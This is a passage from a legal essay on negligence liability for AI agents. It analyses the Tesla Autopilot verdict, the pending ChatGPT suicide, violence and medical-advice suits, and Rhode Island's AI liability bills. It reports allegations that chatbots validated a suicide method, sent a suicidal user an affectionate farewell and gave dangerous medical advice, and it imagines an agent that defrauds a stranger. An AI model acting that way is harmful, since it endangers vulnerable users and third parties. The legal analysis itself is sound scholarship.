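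The three rulings conflict more in their language than on their facts. Riehl had good reason to doubt what he read and did doubt it, while Moffatt had no reason to. A man who calls his own clinic with chest pain, like Moffatt, has no reason to doubt what he is told, and he has far less time to look for a second opinion.

### The verdict against Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car, which had Tesla's Autopilot driver-assistance system, went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. They had been standing beside the SUV, which any driver watching the road would have seen.

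In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash in August 2025 (Claims Journal, 2026). It put the rest of the blame on the driver, McGee, who had already settled with the claimants. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* explains that the jury thought the design and rollout of Autopilot had helped enable the driver's inattention. Tesla had to pay $19.5 million to Benavides's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo, and $200 million in punitive damages. It had reportedly turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial.

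Tesla argued that the driver, McGee, was solely to blame and that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers", as quoted by Carscoops. The jury gave McGee two thirds of the responsibility, but his obvious carelessness did not excuse Tesla, whose product had made that carelessness more likely.

The claim against Tesla was for products liability, so the jury did not have to compare Autopilot with a competent driver. The punitive damages did depend on Tesla's conduct, but they required something much worse than ordinary negligence. The jury instructions, quoted by the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025), defined gross negligence as requiring "a conscious disregard or indifference" to people's lives, safety or rights. A finding that Tesla met that standard gives little guidance on where ordinary negligence begins.

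Judge Beth Bloom refused to set aside the verdict against Tesla in a decision made public on 20 February 2026. She wrote that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla's appeal to the Eleventh Circuit is pending. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) objects that the jury held the driver primarily responsible. U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) summarises a brief from business groups urging the court not to create a duty to adopt "non-standard automotive features".

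That second objection is the tug owner's argument about radios again, and an answer from the Eleventh Circuit could matter well beyond cars.

### Rulings that only let a case continue

Other court rulings against AI companies decide less than the headlines suggest. *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss Robby Starbuck's suit on 24 July 2026. Starbuck alleges that Google's Bard chatbot falsely accused him of sexual assault and linked him to a white supremacist. At this stage a judge asks only whether the claimant could win if the allegations were true. Adams acknowledged "a new frontier for defamation law" but applied ordinary defamation precedents and left the new questions for later.

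Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports an even narrower decision, on whether to pause a case. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. In *Lyons v. OpenAI*, in federal court in San Francisco, his estate alleges that ChatGPT's design contributed to his suicide and that OpenAI failed to warn of the risks. A separate case in a California state court concerns his mother's death. On 13 April 2026, Judge Seeborg declined to pause the federal case because he doubted that the state case would resolve everything in it. Both cases include negligence claims, but Seeborg did not rule on whether anyone had been negligent.

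A woman claims that ChatGPT fuelled her former boyfriend's delusions about her and that he used it to harass her. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that Harold Kahn, a state judge in San Francisco, issued an emergency order requiring OpenAI to keep the man's account suspended until a hearing on 6 May. Such an order contains a possible danger while the court considers the case, but doesn't establish that OpenAI should have noticed the danger earlier.

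### Complaints that no court has tested

The pending suits are much closer to cases of missed warning signs, but so far they are only allegations. In *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, Bond (2026) reported that NPR had counted more than 30 suits over suicides, mass shootings and other harms involving chatbot users, most of them about ChatGPT. Claimants filed another 30 the day her article appeared.

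The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 26 August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT described and validated the method he used. They also allege, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), that OpenAI had technology to block users who sought copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. If true, this could be the most damaging allegation in the case, because OpenAI, like Trans Union in *Cortez*, already had what it needed and the burden of using it would have been small. But blocking a distressed teenager might carry its own risks, which a court would have to count as part of the burden.

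On the day of the suit, OpenAI published a blog post listing safeguards it hoped to improve. It wrote that its top priority was "making sure ChatGPT doesn't make a hard moment worse".

Zane Shamblin, 23, allegedly told ChatGPT at about four in the morning that it was time to end his life. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article in a Minnesota law journal, quotes the affectionate farewell that, according to the complaint, ChatGPT sent in reply. A competent person in any helping role would be very unlikely to answer like that. But OpenAI could argue that a general-purpose chatbot isn't in such a role, and a court would have to address that argument before deciding what competence required.

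*Raine* and *Shamblin* are among twelve cases that a California court has grouped before one judge. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) dates the order to February 2026. Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy organisation that represents some of the families, announced three more negligence suits in October, one over the death of a 15-year-old, and expects its new cases to join the group.

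In the suits over the shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, software did detect the warning sign. On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and a teacher at a local school. Eight months earlier, according to one complaint, OpenAI's automated systems had flagged her ChatGPT account for "gun violence activity and planning". According to the allegations set out in Bond, OpenAI's investigators judged the conversations a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Canadian police. The company's public-relations side allegedly overruled them, and OpenAI closed the account without calling the police. Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which the company says it did not discover until after the shooting.

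OpenAI denies that public relations played any part in the decision or that its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, was involved. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

The complaints allege that OpenAI's staff read and understood the conversations, whereas in *Patco* and *Studco* nobody had looked at the alerts. If that is true, the court could judge the staff's decision by a human standard without settling how good the software should have been. For the second account, the allegation would instead be that OpenAI's systems failed to recognise someone the company had already banned.

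Families of seven victims sued in federal court in San Francisco in April 2026, alleging negligence and a defective product (Michigan Public, 2026). Students, teachers and others who were at the school filed the 30 suits of 2 September. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, said OpenAI had caused these suits by walking away from mediation (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*). Later that month, the province announced its own action in California (Mall, 2026, *B.C. is filing lawsuit against OpenAI in California*).

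OpenAI responded with dozens of motions to dismiss. Its lawyers argue that any legal action belongs in British Columbia (Proctor, 2026, *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). If they win on that point, the families would have to sue in Canada, and the California court would not decide whether OpenAI had been negligent. The cases are still pending. In December, OpenAI lost a bid to keep the shooter's chat logs secret (Global News, *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret*).

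A woman has sued OpenAI in a Florida federal court over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues on the merits that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone. Courts are often reluctant to hold one person liable for another's crime. Since 1976, California has required psychotherapists to take reasonable steps to protect people their patients threaten, but it is far from clear that courts will treat a chatbot company like a therapist.

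Two suits over medical advice are closer to the triage clinic example. A Florida pastor has sued OpenAI in a California state court, alleging that ChatGPT gave him dangerous and inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance. He delayed getting care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs), according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. His case closely resembles the chest-pain call, but the clinic offers its agent to patients specifically to decide how urgently they need care, whereas he consulted a general-purpose product. He may therefore find it harder to show that OpenAI owed him the care expected of a nurse.

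The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping their daughter alive. According to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, they describe this in their complaint as effectively practising medicine without a licence. A court that accepted that description would have an obvious reason to expect a clinician's level of care.

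Google faces a similar complaint in a California state court from the parents of a 13-year-old girl in North Carolina, as Love (2026) reported on 6 November in *Google AI in School Triggered Teen's Mental Health Crisis, Lawsuit Says*. The girl exchanged thousands of messages with Google's AI on a school-issued laptop, many of them about anxiety, depression and ways to commit suicide. Her parents say this had gone on for months by the time the school told them. They allege that Google put the technology into schools without fair warning. Google did not immediately comment. That same week, it switched its AI tools off by default for school accounts, but schools that turn Google Search back on must accept the AI features in it.

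Months of messages would be a much stronger warning sign than one ambiguous remark. But the school also had some means of noticing, so a court that reached the question of fault might divide it, as the jury did in *Benavides*.

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. Florida had done so in June, and Texas followed later in October, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. The main charge in the eight suits is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The suits' examples include dangerous medical advice and failures to discourage suicide and violence.

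Under that theory, a court compares the product with OpenAI's statements about it. A state could win without showing that a careful developer would have caught any particular warning sign, and OpenAI could in principle have defeated the claim by promising less. Iowa also brings a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, the closest any of the eight states comes to addressing agents that act by themselves. OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect, and that it wants to work with states on industry-wide rules (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026).

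### Why there is so little precedent on the standard

Only two of the courts in the table below asked about ordinary care, and neither said much about what it requires.

| Case | Question before the court | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Moffatt* | Did the airline take reasonable care over accuracy? | Closed, claimant won |
| *Walters* | Did OpenAI fall short of a reasonable publisher's care? | Closed, OpenAI won |
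| Google's summaries in Germany | Does Google answer for the summary as its own statement? | Google lost in June |
| *Benavides* | Did the product help cause the crash, and what was Tesla's share? | On appeal |
| *Starbuck* | Could the allegations amount to defamation? | Proceeding |
| *Lyons* | Should the federal court wait for the state court? | Proceeding |
| Tumbler Ridge suits | Which country's courts should hear them? | Pending |
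| Grouped ChatGPT cases | Should one judge manage them all? | Pending |

Settlements are one reason courts have issued few rulings. According to Carscoops, Tesla usually wins cases like *Benavides* or settles them before a verdict. *Nilsson v. General Motors*, an early suit over a self-driving car, settled, and so did *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, over a teenager's suicide, after a judge had let it proceed. Successful mediation over Tumbler Ridge would probably also have prevented a ruling. The cases that settle may well be those with the most obvious missed warning signs, because a company has little reason to let a jury see them. If so, the published rulings will over-represent weak claims like Walters's.

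Claimants also have good reasons to avoid the question of whether to compare an AI with a nurse, a reasonable person or another AI. The grouped California suits are officially called the "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases". A claim that a product is defective focuses on its design, so the claimant may not have to prove what a careful company would have done. Some of the negligence claims also skip that step by relying on "negligence per se", which means that breaking a safety statute counts as carelessness in itself. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on a law professors' blog, lists details of eight of the cases from the lawyers' motion, and four of the eight rely on negligence per se. If a claimant wins that way, the court doesn't have to choose a comparator.

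Och (2026), in *Negligence & AI*, also notes that courts are slow. By the time a case is decided, the technology and the industry's habits have changed, and what was unforeseeable one year may be foreseeable the next. In *Benavides*, the crash happened in 2019, the verdict came in 2025 and an appeal is still open. Och, a lawyer who advises companies, expects causation to be the hardest element for many claimants to prove. A model's behaviour can be opaque, updates make it difficult to establish which version caused the harm, and several people may have made decisions before the harm occurred. These difficulties apply more to the chatbot suits than to the triage clinic, whose agent gave one recorded piece of advice to one caller.

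The United States has no single federal standard for AI either, so Och expects courts to determine what counts as reasonable care from industry practice, voluntary frameworks, expert evidence and companies' own policies. A claimant can use those policies against a company by presenting a public promise as the standard the company set for itself. After the first Tumbler Ridge suits, OpenAI wrote that it notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The families' lawyers will presumably quote that sentence alongside the investigators' alleged finding of a credible threat. OpenAI could answer that it published the sentence after the shooting, and that a threat can be credible without being imminent.

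## The view that fault lies with those who built, chose and supervised the agent

The most conservative view of a missed warning sign leaves existing law almost unchanged. On this view, an AI agent owes nobody a duty and has no intentions for a court to examine, so the court should ask whether people and firms took reasonable care when they designed, tested, configured and monitored it. The court already took this approach in *Thompson*, the 1982 credit-file case, where the bureau lost because people had written a poor matching rule and never audited the results.

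### Treating the agent as a risk that people create

Many legal rules depend on what somebody knew or intended. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Yale law professors Ayres and Balkin (2024) worry that a firm could escape those rules by handing the work to software, which has no intentions in the human sense. They would apply objective standards instead. They argue that the law considers people's state of mind mainly to protect their freedom. For example, a speaker who could lose a lawsuit over any honest mistake might stay silent. This reason doesn't apply to a program, which has no freedom to protect and doesn't fear lawsuits.

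Negligence is already an objective standard, so it needs little change. Ayres and Balkin compare a firm that uses AI with a principal, in law someone on whose behalf an agent acts. A principal can be liable for what its agents do in its service, and for training or supervising them badly. Ayres and Balkin add that a firm should not owe less care because it has replaced a person with an AI agent.

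One of their examples is a language model that invents crimes and attributes them to a real person. They think the model is better compared with a badly designed product than with a careless journalist, because it does not research a topic or check sources. Its designers should choose training material carefully, build filters, test for problems and keep updating the system, and a warning to users does not excuse careless design. Each firm's duties depend on its role, since one may train a model, another adapt it and a third offer it to the public. The judge in *Walters* later did compare OpenAI with a publisher, but she too looked at the company's procedures.

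In *AI Malpractice*, Choi (2024) thinks that commentators who treat an AI system like a person and those who treat it like a finished product both tend to overlook the human work behind it. That work is often easier to examine than the model. Perhaps nobody will ever be able to explain the agent's advice in the short call about chest pain, but people made the decisions behind the agent over months and left records of them in test results, settings and emails about complaints.

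### What the developer and the clinic could have done

According to Herbosch (2025) in *Liability for AI Agents*, reasonable care might require a developer to build a reliable system and tell deployers how to use it reliably. Neither duty requires perfection, and at some point further training costs more than it is worth. A developer is not necessarily negligent for building an agent that performs worse than people, since the agent may be cheaper or easier to access. But matching human performance may not be enough once better systems are available.

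Reliability is also hard to reduce to one number. A triage agent can miss an emergency or raise a false alarm, and one that sent an ambulance to every caller would miss no emergencies but would be useless for triage. The total miss rate would also hide the agent's failures on textbook heart attacks, just as a recall check would.

The deployer's duty comes from its relationship with the person harmed, and Herbosch thinks using an agent does not raise the standard. The clinic has to choose an agent suited to the job and supervise it. If nobody can realistically check each of the agent's decisions, he argues, the court should focus on the clinic's decision to use the agent and its decision to keep using it.

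For the triage agent, four precautions seem obvious. The figures below follow from the invented rate of 15 textbook misses per 1,000 emergencies.

| Precaution | Who could have taken it | Likely effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test the agent on textbook emergencies | Developer before sale, clinic before launch | Even a mixed test of 200 emergencies has a 95% chance of revealing at least one textbook miss |
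| Send callers with listed symptoms to a nurse | Developer builds the rule, clinic switches it on | Prevents 14 of the 15 misses |
| Review a sample of calls | Clinic | Depends heavily on how the clinic picks the calls |
| Act on earlier complaints | Clinic, and a developer that hears from many clinics | Stops repeats, but only after someone has complained |

Random sampling would be a slow way to find the problem. A clinic that reviewed a random 1% of calls, the share of mid-sized cheques that Zapata's bank sampled, would find a textbook miss about once in every 6,700 emergencies. It would find the problem much sooner if it reviewed every call in which someone mentioned chest pain and the agent did not send help. Complaints could matter most in court, as they did in *Cortez*, because a clinic that has heard about one such call can hardly say it did not know the agent made this kind of mistake.

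The clinic also can't rely entirely on the developer's tests. Choi notes that AI systems often do worse in use than in testing, and that a medical system trained in a well-funded hospital may not suit a poorer one. A clinic whose patients describe pain in another dialect or through an interpreter would have good reason to run its own tests.

A failure to take a precaution leads to liability only if it caused the harm. Herbosch warns that this can be difficult to prove, because a carefully built agent makes mistakes too. The difficulty depends on which failure the man complains about. Suppose he complains that the clinic should have passed textbook callers to a nurse. She would have caught 14 of the 15, so there is a 93% chance that he would have received the right advice. Suppose instead he complains that the developer stopped training too early, and that more training would have cut the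 agent's misses from 40 to 30. Without evidence about which misses it would have prevented, there is only a 25% chance that his was one of them. He then loses under the usual test, which asks whether the failure more likely than not caused the harm. Some courts, mostly in medical malpractice cases, compensate people for the lost chance itself, and Herbosch thinks they should do the same when the medical care involves AI.

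### Ordinary care or a professional standard

Whether a developer took reasonable care may depend on who sets the standard. American juries can find the customary practice of most trades careless, but they generally have to accept the customs of professions such as medicine. Choi points out that the professional standard is not simply a higher one, since a profession may demand more or less of its members than a jury would.

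In his view, courts should judge an occupation by its own customs when three conditions hold. The work must depend on judgement because the science is uncertain, even competent practitioners must be unable to avoid some bad outcomes, and society must need the service badly enough to tolerate those outcomes.

AI development clearly meets the condition about bad outcomes, but Choi is less sure that it meets the one about judgement. Developers choose learning algorithms and initial settings largely by trial and error, but much of their other work is routine. They can also measure a model's errors more easily than those of ordinary software, so experts might come to agree on minimum standards.

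In 2024 Choi did not think society depended on AI yet. He compared it to early aviation, which the first *Restatement of Torts* classed as "ultrahazardous" in 1938, partly because flying was not yet common or essential. Aircraft operators faced strict liability for crashes, and Choi preferred the same rule for AI in the short term. Later, he thought, courts could use the professional standard where experts disagree and ordinary reasonable care where they agree.

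AI is now much more widely used, so by Choi's own test the case for strict liability has probably weakened. For an obvious miss, the choice between the professional standard and ordinary reasonable care may matter less than it seems. An expert is very unlikely to testify that a developer may sell a triage agent without trying it on crushing chest pain. The choice would matter if most developers skipped that check, because only the professional standard would then protect them.

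### How defendants share the cost

If the developer and the clinic were both careless, a court has to divide responsibility between them. Suppose the man's loss is $500,000, made up of $300,000 in lost wages and medical bills and $200,000 for pain and suffering. The jury puts 60% of the blame on the clinic and 40% on the developer. The developer has gone bankrupt, so how much the man receives depends on where he sues.

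| Rule | Clinic pays | Man goes without |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each defendant is liable for the whole loss, as in England | $500,000 | Nothing |
| Each is liable for the whole financial loss but only its share of the rest, as in California | $420,000 | $80,000 |
| Each is liable only for its share, as in Florida | $300,000 | $200,000 |

Under Florida's rule, the claimants in *Benavides* could recover only Tesla's 33% share of about $129 million in compensation, which was $42.6 million, and could not make Tesla pay the driver's share. Under the English rule, a defendant that pays more than its share can claim the excess from the others, but a claim against a bankrupt developer is worth little.

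Contracts can move the cost again. The developer may promise to reimburse the clinic for claims, or the reverse. Software suppliers often cap what they will pay at roughly a year's fees. If the clinic pays $60,000 a year for the agent under such a contract, it might recover only $60,000 of a solvent developer's $200,000 share. The man never signed the contract, so the cap does not stop him from suing the developer directly. English law does not let a business exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, but two businesses can agree which of them will bear the cost.

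Herbosch also argues that the more a deployer knows about an agent's limits, the more care it should take. A developer who told the clinic plainly that the agent sometimes missed heart attacks would have a better defence, and the clinic would have a worse one if it kept using the agent as before. But this gives developers a reason to warn about everything, and Herbosch notes that people who see too many warnings stop paying attention to them.

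### California's bar on blaming the AI

Under California's Assembly Bill 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the claimant may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". That wording would cover both the triage clinic and the developer of its AI.

The statute doesn't make anyone liable, and a claimant in negligence still has to prove carelessness. It also preserves other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. The clinic could show that it had tested the agent properly, that an ambulance would have come too late anyway, or that the developer had hidden a known fault.

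So the practical effect may be modest, because blaming the software was already a poor argument, as Air Canada found in *Moffatt*. The difficult cases will be those where a developer says that nobody could have predicted what the agent did. The statute bars that argument if it means that the agent acted by itself, but allows it if it means that the harm was unforeseeable, and the evidence for both claims would be much the same.

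### Errors that more care would not prevent

Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, doubts that negligence law can cope with AI. The paper mainly concerns tools that advise a person, such as software that suggests a diagnosis to a doctor. Selbst starts from the premise that nobody can breach a duty of care unless some amount of care would have prevented the harm.

He distinguishes AI that copies a human skill from AI that tries to exceed one. If a car's vision system fails to recognise a bus, anyone watching can see the mistake. But more often, he argues, AI is meant to find patterns that people can't see. A spam filter weighs how often particular words appear across millions of emails. A person would think in terms of phishing or Viagra adverts, so even a full account of the filter's calculations would not help them much in deciding when to overrule it.

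A doctor using a diagnostic tool of this kind may be unable to tell its mistakes from its insights. Taking more care does not help if there is nothing to check the answer against. Limited human attention, which researchers have since tested in experiments, makes checking harder.

Selbst also sees a gap between the people who build AI and those who use it. Courts usually learn what careful use of a new technology looks like as people gain experience with it. This is harder with AI because companies keep their methods secret, the systems change quickly, and a tool that works in one setting may fail in another. He does not want the law simply to hold the manufacturer liable, because professionals could then shed their own duty of care by "buying a fancier computer".

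He fears that AI could reduce total injuries but leave the people it does injure with nobody to sue, because mistakes would become a statistically predictable result of the technology and no longer the user's fault. At a minimum, he thinks legislation may have to require AI that people can interpret and inspect.

Much of this does not fit the chest-pain call. The agent was copying a human skill, and almost anyone who heard the call would have known the advice was wrong, but no user was there to hear it. The relevant care is therefore what the developer and the clinic did beforehand, and they could have tested the agent on textbook heart attacks without understanding how the model worked.

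Selbst's objection is stronger for the agent's other 25 misses. Some of those callers may have had vague symptoms that the agent weighed in a way no nurse could follow. The firms would have known that some misses like these would happen, but perhaps not which calls to worry about or what to change.

### Foreseeing the type of harm

Developers may also say that they could not have foreseen this particular mistake. Herbosch replies that, as with causation, only the category of harm has to be foreseeable. Abungu (2026) takes the same approach in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, borrowing an example about two friends who drive home equally drunk. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. They are equally negligent because they create the same range of foreseeable dangers.

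American courts may consider foreseeability when deciding whether the defendant owed a duty, whether it breached that duty, and whether the harm was too remote. Abungu thinks the law on breach and remoteness already gives both sides a fair chance, because juries usually decide those questions on the evidence. He is more concerned about duty, which the judge decides. In some states, including New York, judges look closely at the facts at this stage and may dismiss a claim before a jury hears it.

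He imagines a hospital agent that schedules operations and wrongly moves a critical heart patient down the list. The patient dies. The developer argues that no reasonable developer could have predicted the interaction between the agent's planning and the hospital's data that caused the mistake. In a state that examines the details at the duty stage, that argument could end the case.

Under Abungu's proposal, the judge would ask only whether the case involved personal injury from the misuse, malfunction or misalignment of an agent (misalignment means that the agent pursued something other than what people intended). The heart patient's case would pass that test, and a jury could then decide whether the developer had been careless.

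Abungu defends this by arguing that developers choose to make their systems opaque. They could use simpler models whose steps people can follow, such as decision trees, but they use large neural networks because these perform better. He thinks it would be unfair to let them rely on unpredictability they created.

That is only partly convincing. No decision tree could hold a telephone conversation with a frightened patient, so the developer's choice may have been between an opaque triage agent and none. But the developer still chose to sell the opaque one and knew roughly what could go wrong, since the obvious danger when a triage agent fails is that somebody who needs an ambulance doesn't get one.

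The man's claim is therefore unlikely to fail for lack of foreseeability. But Selbst's more basic point still holds, because someone can know that a type of harm will occur without having a reasonable way to prevent it. Abungu leaves the jury to decide whether the harm could reasonably have been prevented. His proposal also covers only personal injury claims against developers, so it would not help a company whose payment agent sent money to a fraudster.

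### When everyone took care

A patient has no claim in negligence against anyone if no reasonable precaution would have prevented the agent's mistake. Suppose the developer had tested the agent on thousands of textbook emergencies, the clinic had switched on the referral rule and reviewed the riskiest calls, and nobody had complained. A man calls to say that it feels as if somebody is sitting on his chest and his arm has gone heavy. The rule searches for "pain" and several similar words, but he uses none of them, and the agent tells him to wait until tomorrow. Nearly every nurse would have understood him, but he would still have no claim if reasonable precautions could not have prevented the mistake.

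Supporters of this view can answer that negligence law has always left some people without compensation. The water company in the 1856 case did not have to pay for the damage after an extraordinary frost, and a doctor who gives competent care is not liable if the patient dies. Cases like the man's may also be rare, since a good expert witness can often identify another precaution the defendants should have taken, such as adding "heavy" to the list of words. But such a precaution is easier to see after the call than before it, and courts try not to judge care with hindsight.

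Herbosch objects to leaving the loss with the victim, who could have done nothing to avoid it. He thinks existing negligence law can handle AI agents but would prefer developers to be strictly liable for most of the harm their agents cause. Where society as a whole benefits from an agent, he would use insurance or public money to spread some of the cost.

The stronger objection is that the man would probably have had a claim before the clinic bought the agent. If a nurse had given him the same advice, a court would very likely have found her careless. The clinic would have had to pay as her employer, even if it had chosen, trained and supervised her well. By replacing her with software, the clinic has reduced what it owes him, which Ayres and Balkin say a firm should not be able to do. Asking only whether the clinic was careful does not solve this. Ayres and Balkin's comparison with a principal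 who answers for an agent's acts might solve it, but the court would then have to judge the advice itself and decide what standard an AI agent has to meet.

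## The view that the agent should be judged as a competent person doing the same job

Some legal scholars and legislators would judge the agent's advice as if a person had given it. If that person would have been negligent, the caller with the heavy arm would have a claim, and a firm would have to pay, as an employer pays for an employee's carelessness.

Huberman (2021), in *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm*, gives the example of a self-driving car that misses a stop sign and injures a pedestrian. The car was negligent if and only if a reasonable driver would have noticed the sign and avoided the collision. The court looks at what the car did and can ignore how its software works. This test is easiest to apply when the miss is obvious, because the claimant needs a witness who knows the job, not one who can explain a neural network.

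### Equal treatment and the employer analogy

A patient who calls the clinic can't choose whether a nurse or a program answers, and the damage to his heart is the same either way. It seems unfair for his right to compensation to depend on a staffing decision he knew nothing about. A TidBITS forum post, *People and Companies Should Be Legally Liable for Their AI Agents*, quotes a similar argument from Schneier. A company is liable for its human writers' inaccuracies and a doctor for dangerously wrong advice, so letting businesses blame faulty AI would be "a massive handout to companies". It would also give them a new reason to replace people. Diamantis (2022), in *Employed Algorithms*, thinks some corporations have already noticed this and are automating quickly to limit their liability.

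On the triage figures, the clinic would almost certainly have to pay for the 1 textbook call that nurses would miss, but if it had taken reasonable care, it would pay for none of the agent's 15 misses.

Huberman uses the employer analogy to explain why a firm that did nothing wrong should pay. He points out that hiring people isn't careless, but it gives them opportunities to make the mistakes that go with the job, and no employer controls its staff completely. The same is true of a firm that deploys an AI agent. Employees and agents both work towards the firm's goals, so he would make the deployer liable for wrongs an agent commits in the course of its deployment.

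*Governing AI Agents* (2025) explains that American agency law makes a principal liable for wrongs an agent commits within its authority, as well as for supervising the agent badly. This rule would help the patient, but it assumes that the agent can commit a wrong, which software cannot do in English law.

Huberman would avoid this problem by treating AI agents as "pure legal agents", whose acts have legal consequences for the deployer but which have no legal personality of their own. He accepts that this is a fiction and says it implies nothing about whether machines have minds. In practice, the clinic could not recover its money from the software, whereas an employer can sometimes recover money from an employee.

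It is less clear which firm is the employer. Diamantis would say it is any corporation that substantially controls an algorithm and substantially benefits from it. The clinic saves on nurses' wages and decides when the triage agent answers the phone, while the developer controls the model and collects the fees, so both might qualify. *AI Agents are not ready* treats this as a serious objection, because trainers, hosts, application developers and users all shape what an agent does, and agency law presupposes one principal and one agent. I don't think this objection defeats the view.

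 English courts have occasionally held two firms liable for the same worker when both were directing the work.

Diamantis is cautious about the analogy. In *Vicarious Liability for AI* (2023), he sets out criteria that any AI liability scheme should meet, including that it produce good outcomes, have a realistic chance of adoption and encourage explainable programs. He concludes that most available models fail these criteria, though he hopes their failures will point to a better model.

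Employers also aren't usually liable for harm an employee causes while pursuing business of his own, which lawyers call a "frolic". *Acting with AI* (2026) applies this idea to agents that drift away from what their users wanted. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, imagines an agent that goes online to buy party supplies and defrauds a stranger in an unrelated exchange. It would be hard to call that fraud part of the agent's job. The chest-pain call was part of the triage agent's job, since its whole job was deciding how urgently callers needed care.

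### Rhode Island's bill, clause by clause

Four members of Rhode Island's House of Representatives tried to write this view into law in February 2026. Their bill, H 8052, *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (Rhode Island General Assembly, 2026), would make developers pay for injuries their AI systems cause "regardless of the degree of care they exercised", except in defamation cases.

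On its own, that clause would impose strict liability. But the bill also requires that the system did something that would amount to negligence, an intentional wrong or a crime if "an adult human of sound mind" had done it. The developer's liability therefore depends on the agent's care, regardless of the developer's own. This puts the developer in much the same position as an employer whose employee has been careless.

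Another clause excludes conduct that a user or intermediary intended or negligently caused. An intermediary is anyone who fine-tuned the system, built software around it or otherwise modified it. If the clinic had carelessly switched off a rule that sent chest-pain callers to a nurse, the patient would have to sue the clinic under ordinary law. The clause seems to release the developer completely, even if the clinic's carelessness was only part of the cause. That is harsher on the patient than the usual practice of dividing responsibility, especially if the clinic can't pay.

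For wrongs that depend on a state of mind, such as fraud, the bill presumes that the system had the state of mind a person acting the same way would have had. The developer can try to rebut this presumption, but not by arguing that AI can't have mental states. The presumption would hardly affect the chest-pain call, because negligence doesn't depend on what a nurse intended.

The developer has a defence if it proves that the system met the standard of care for humans who perform the same function. This defence mostly repeats the human-conduct test, but it uses the right comparator, a triage nurse instead of any sane adult. A developer might also use it to argue from averages, saying that an agent with a 4% miss rate met the standard of nurses who miss 6%, although negligence law normally looks at the particular act.

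There is also a defence for a "capabilities failure", where the system performs worse than its user expected but does nothing that would be wrongful in a person. For example, if an agent missed an emergency that no nurse would have caught, the developer would have a defence even if it had advertised that the agent catches 99% of emergencies.

The Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025), bill H 5224, was an earlier and narrower version.

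| | H 5224 (2025) | H 8052 (2026) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Systems covered | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, and some expensive modifications of them | Any AI system |
| Who could claim | Only people who were not using the model | Anyone injured |
| Developer not liable if a user or intermediary | Intended the conduct or could reasonably have anticipated it | Intended the conduct or caused it by negligence |
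| What the two defences defeat | Strict liability under the bill | All liability, including under existing law |

The 2026 change to the exclusion helps patients by closing a gap in the 2025 wording. The clinic knows that its agent misses some emergencies, so under the 2025 wording a developer could argue that the clinic should have anticipated this one. If the clinic had still used the agent with reasonable care, nobody would have had to pay.

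The change to the defences could hurt claimants. Ramakrishnan describes a model that looks up a mushroom in a database supplied by its developer and wrongly tells a user that the mushroom is edible. The model may have met the standard of a reasonable person, even though the developer was careless in supplying a bad database. Under the 2025 bill, the user could still have sued the developer for ordinary negligence. The 2026 bill makes the human-standard defence "absolute", so the developer might escape that claim too.

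The 2026 defences also refer to a "covered model", a term that only the 2025 bill defines. This looks like a drafting mistake, and a court would have had to decide whether the defences applied to every AI system.

### The arguments over the bill

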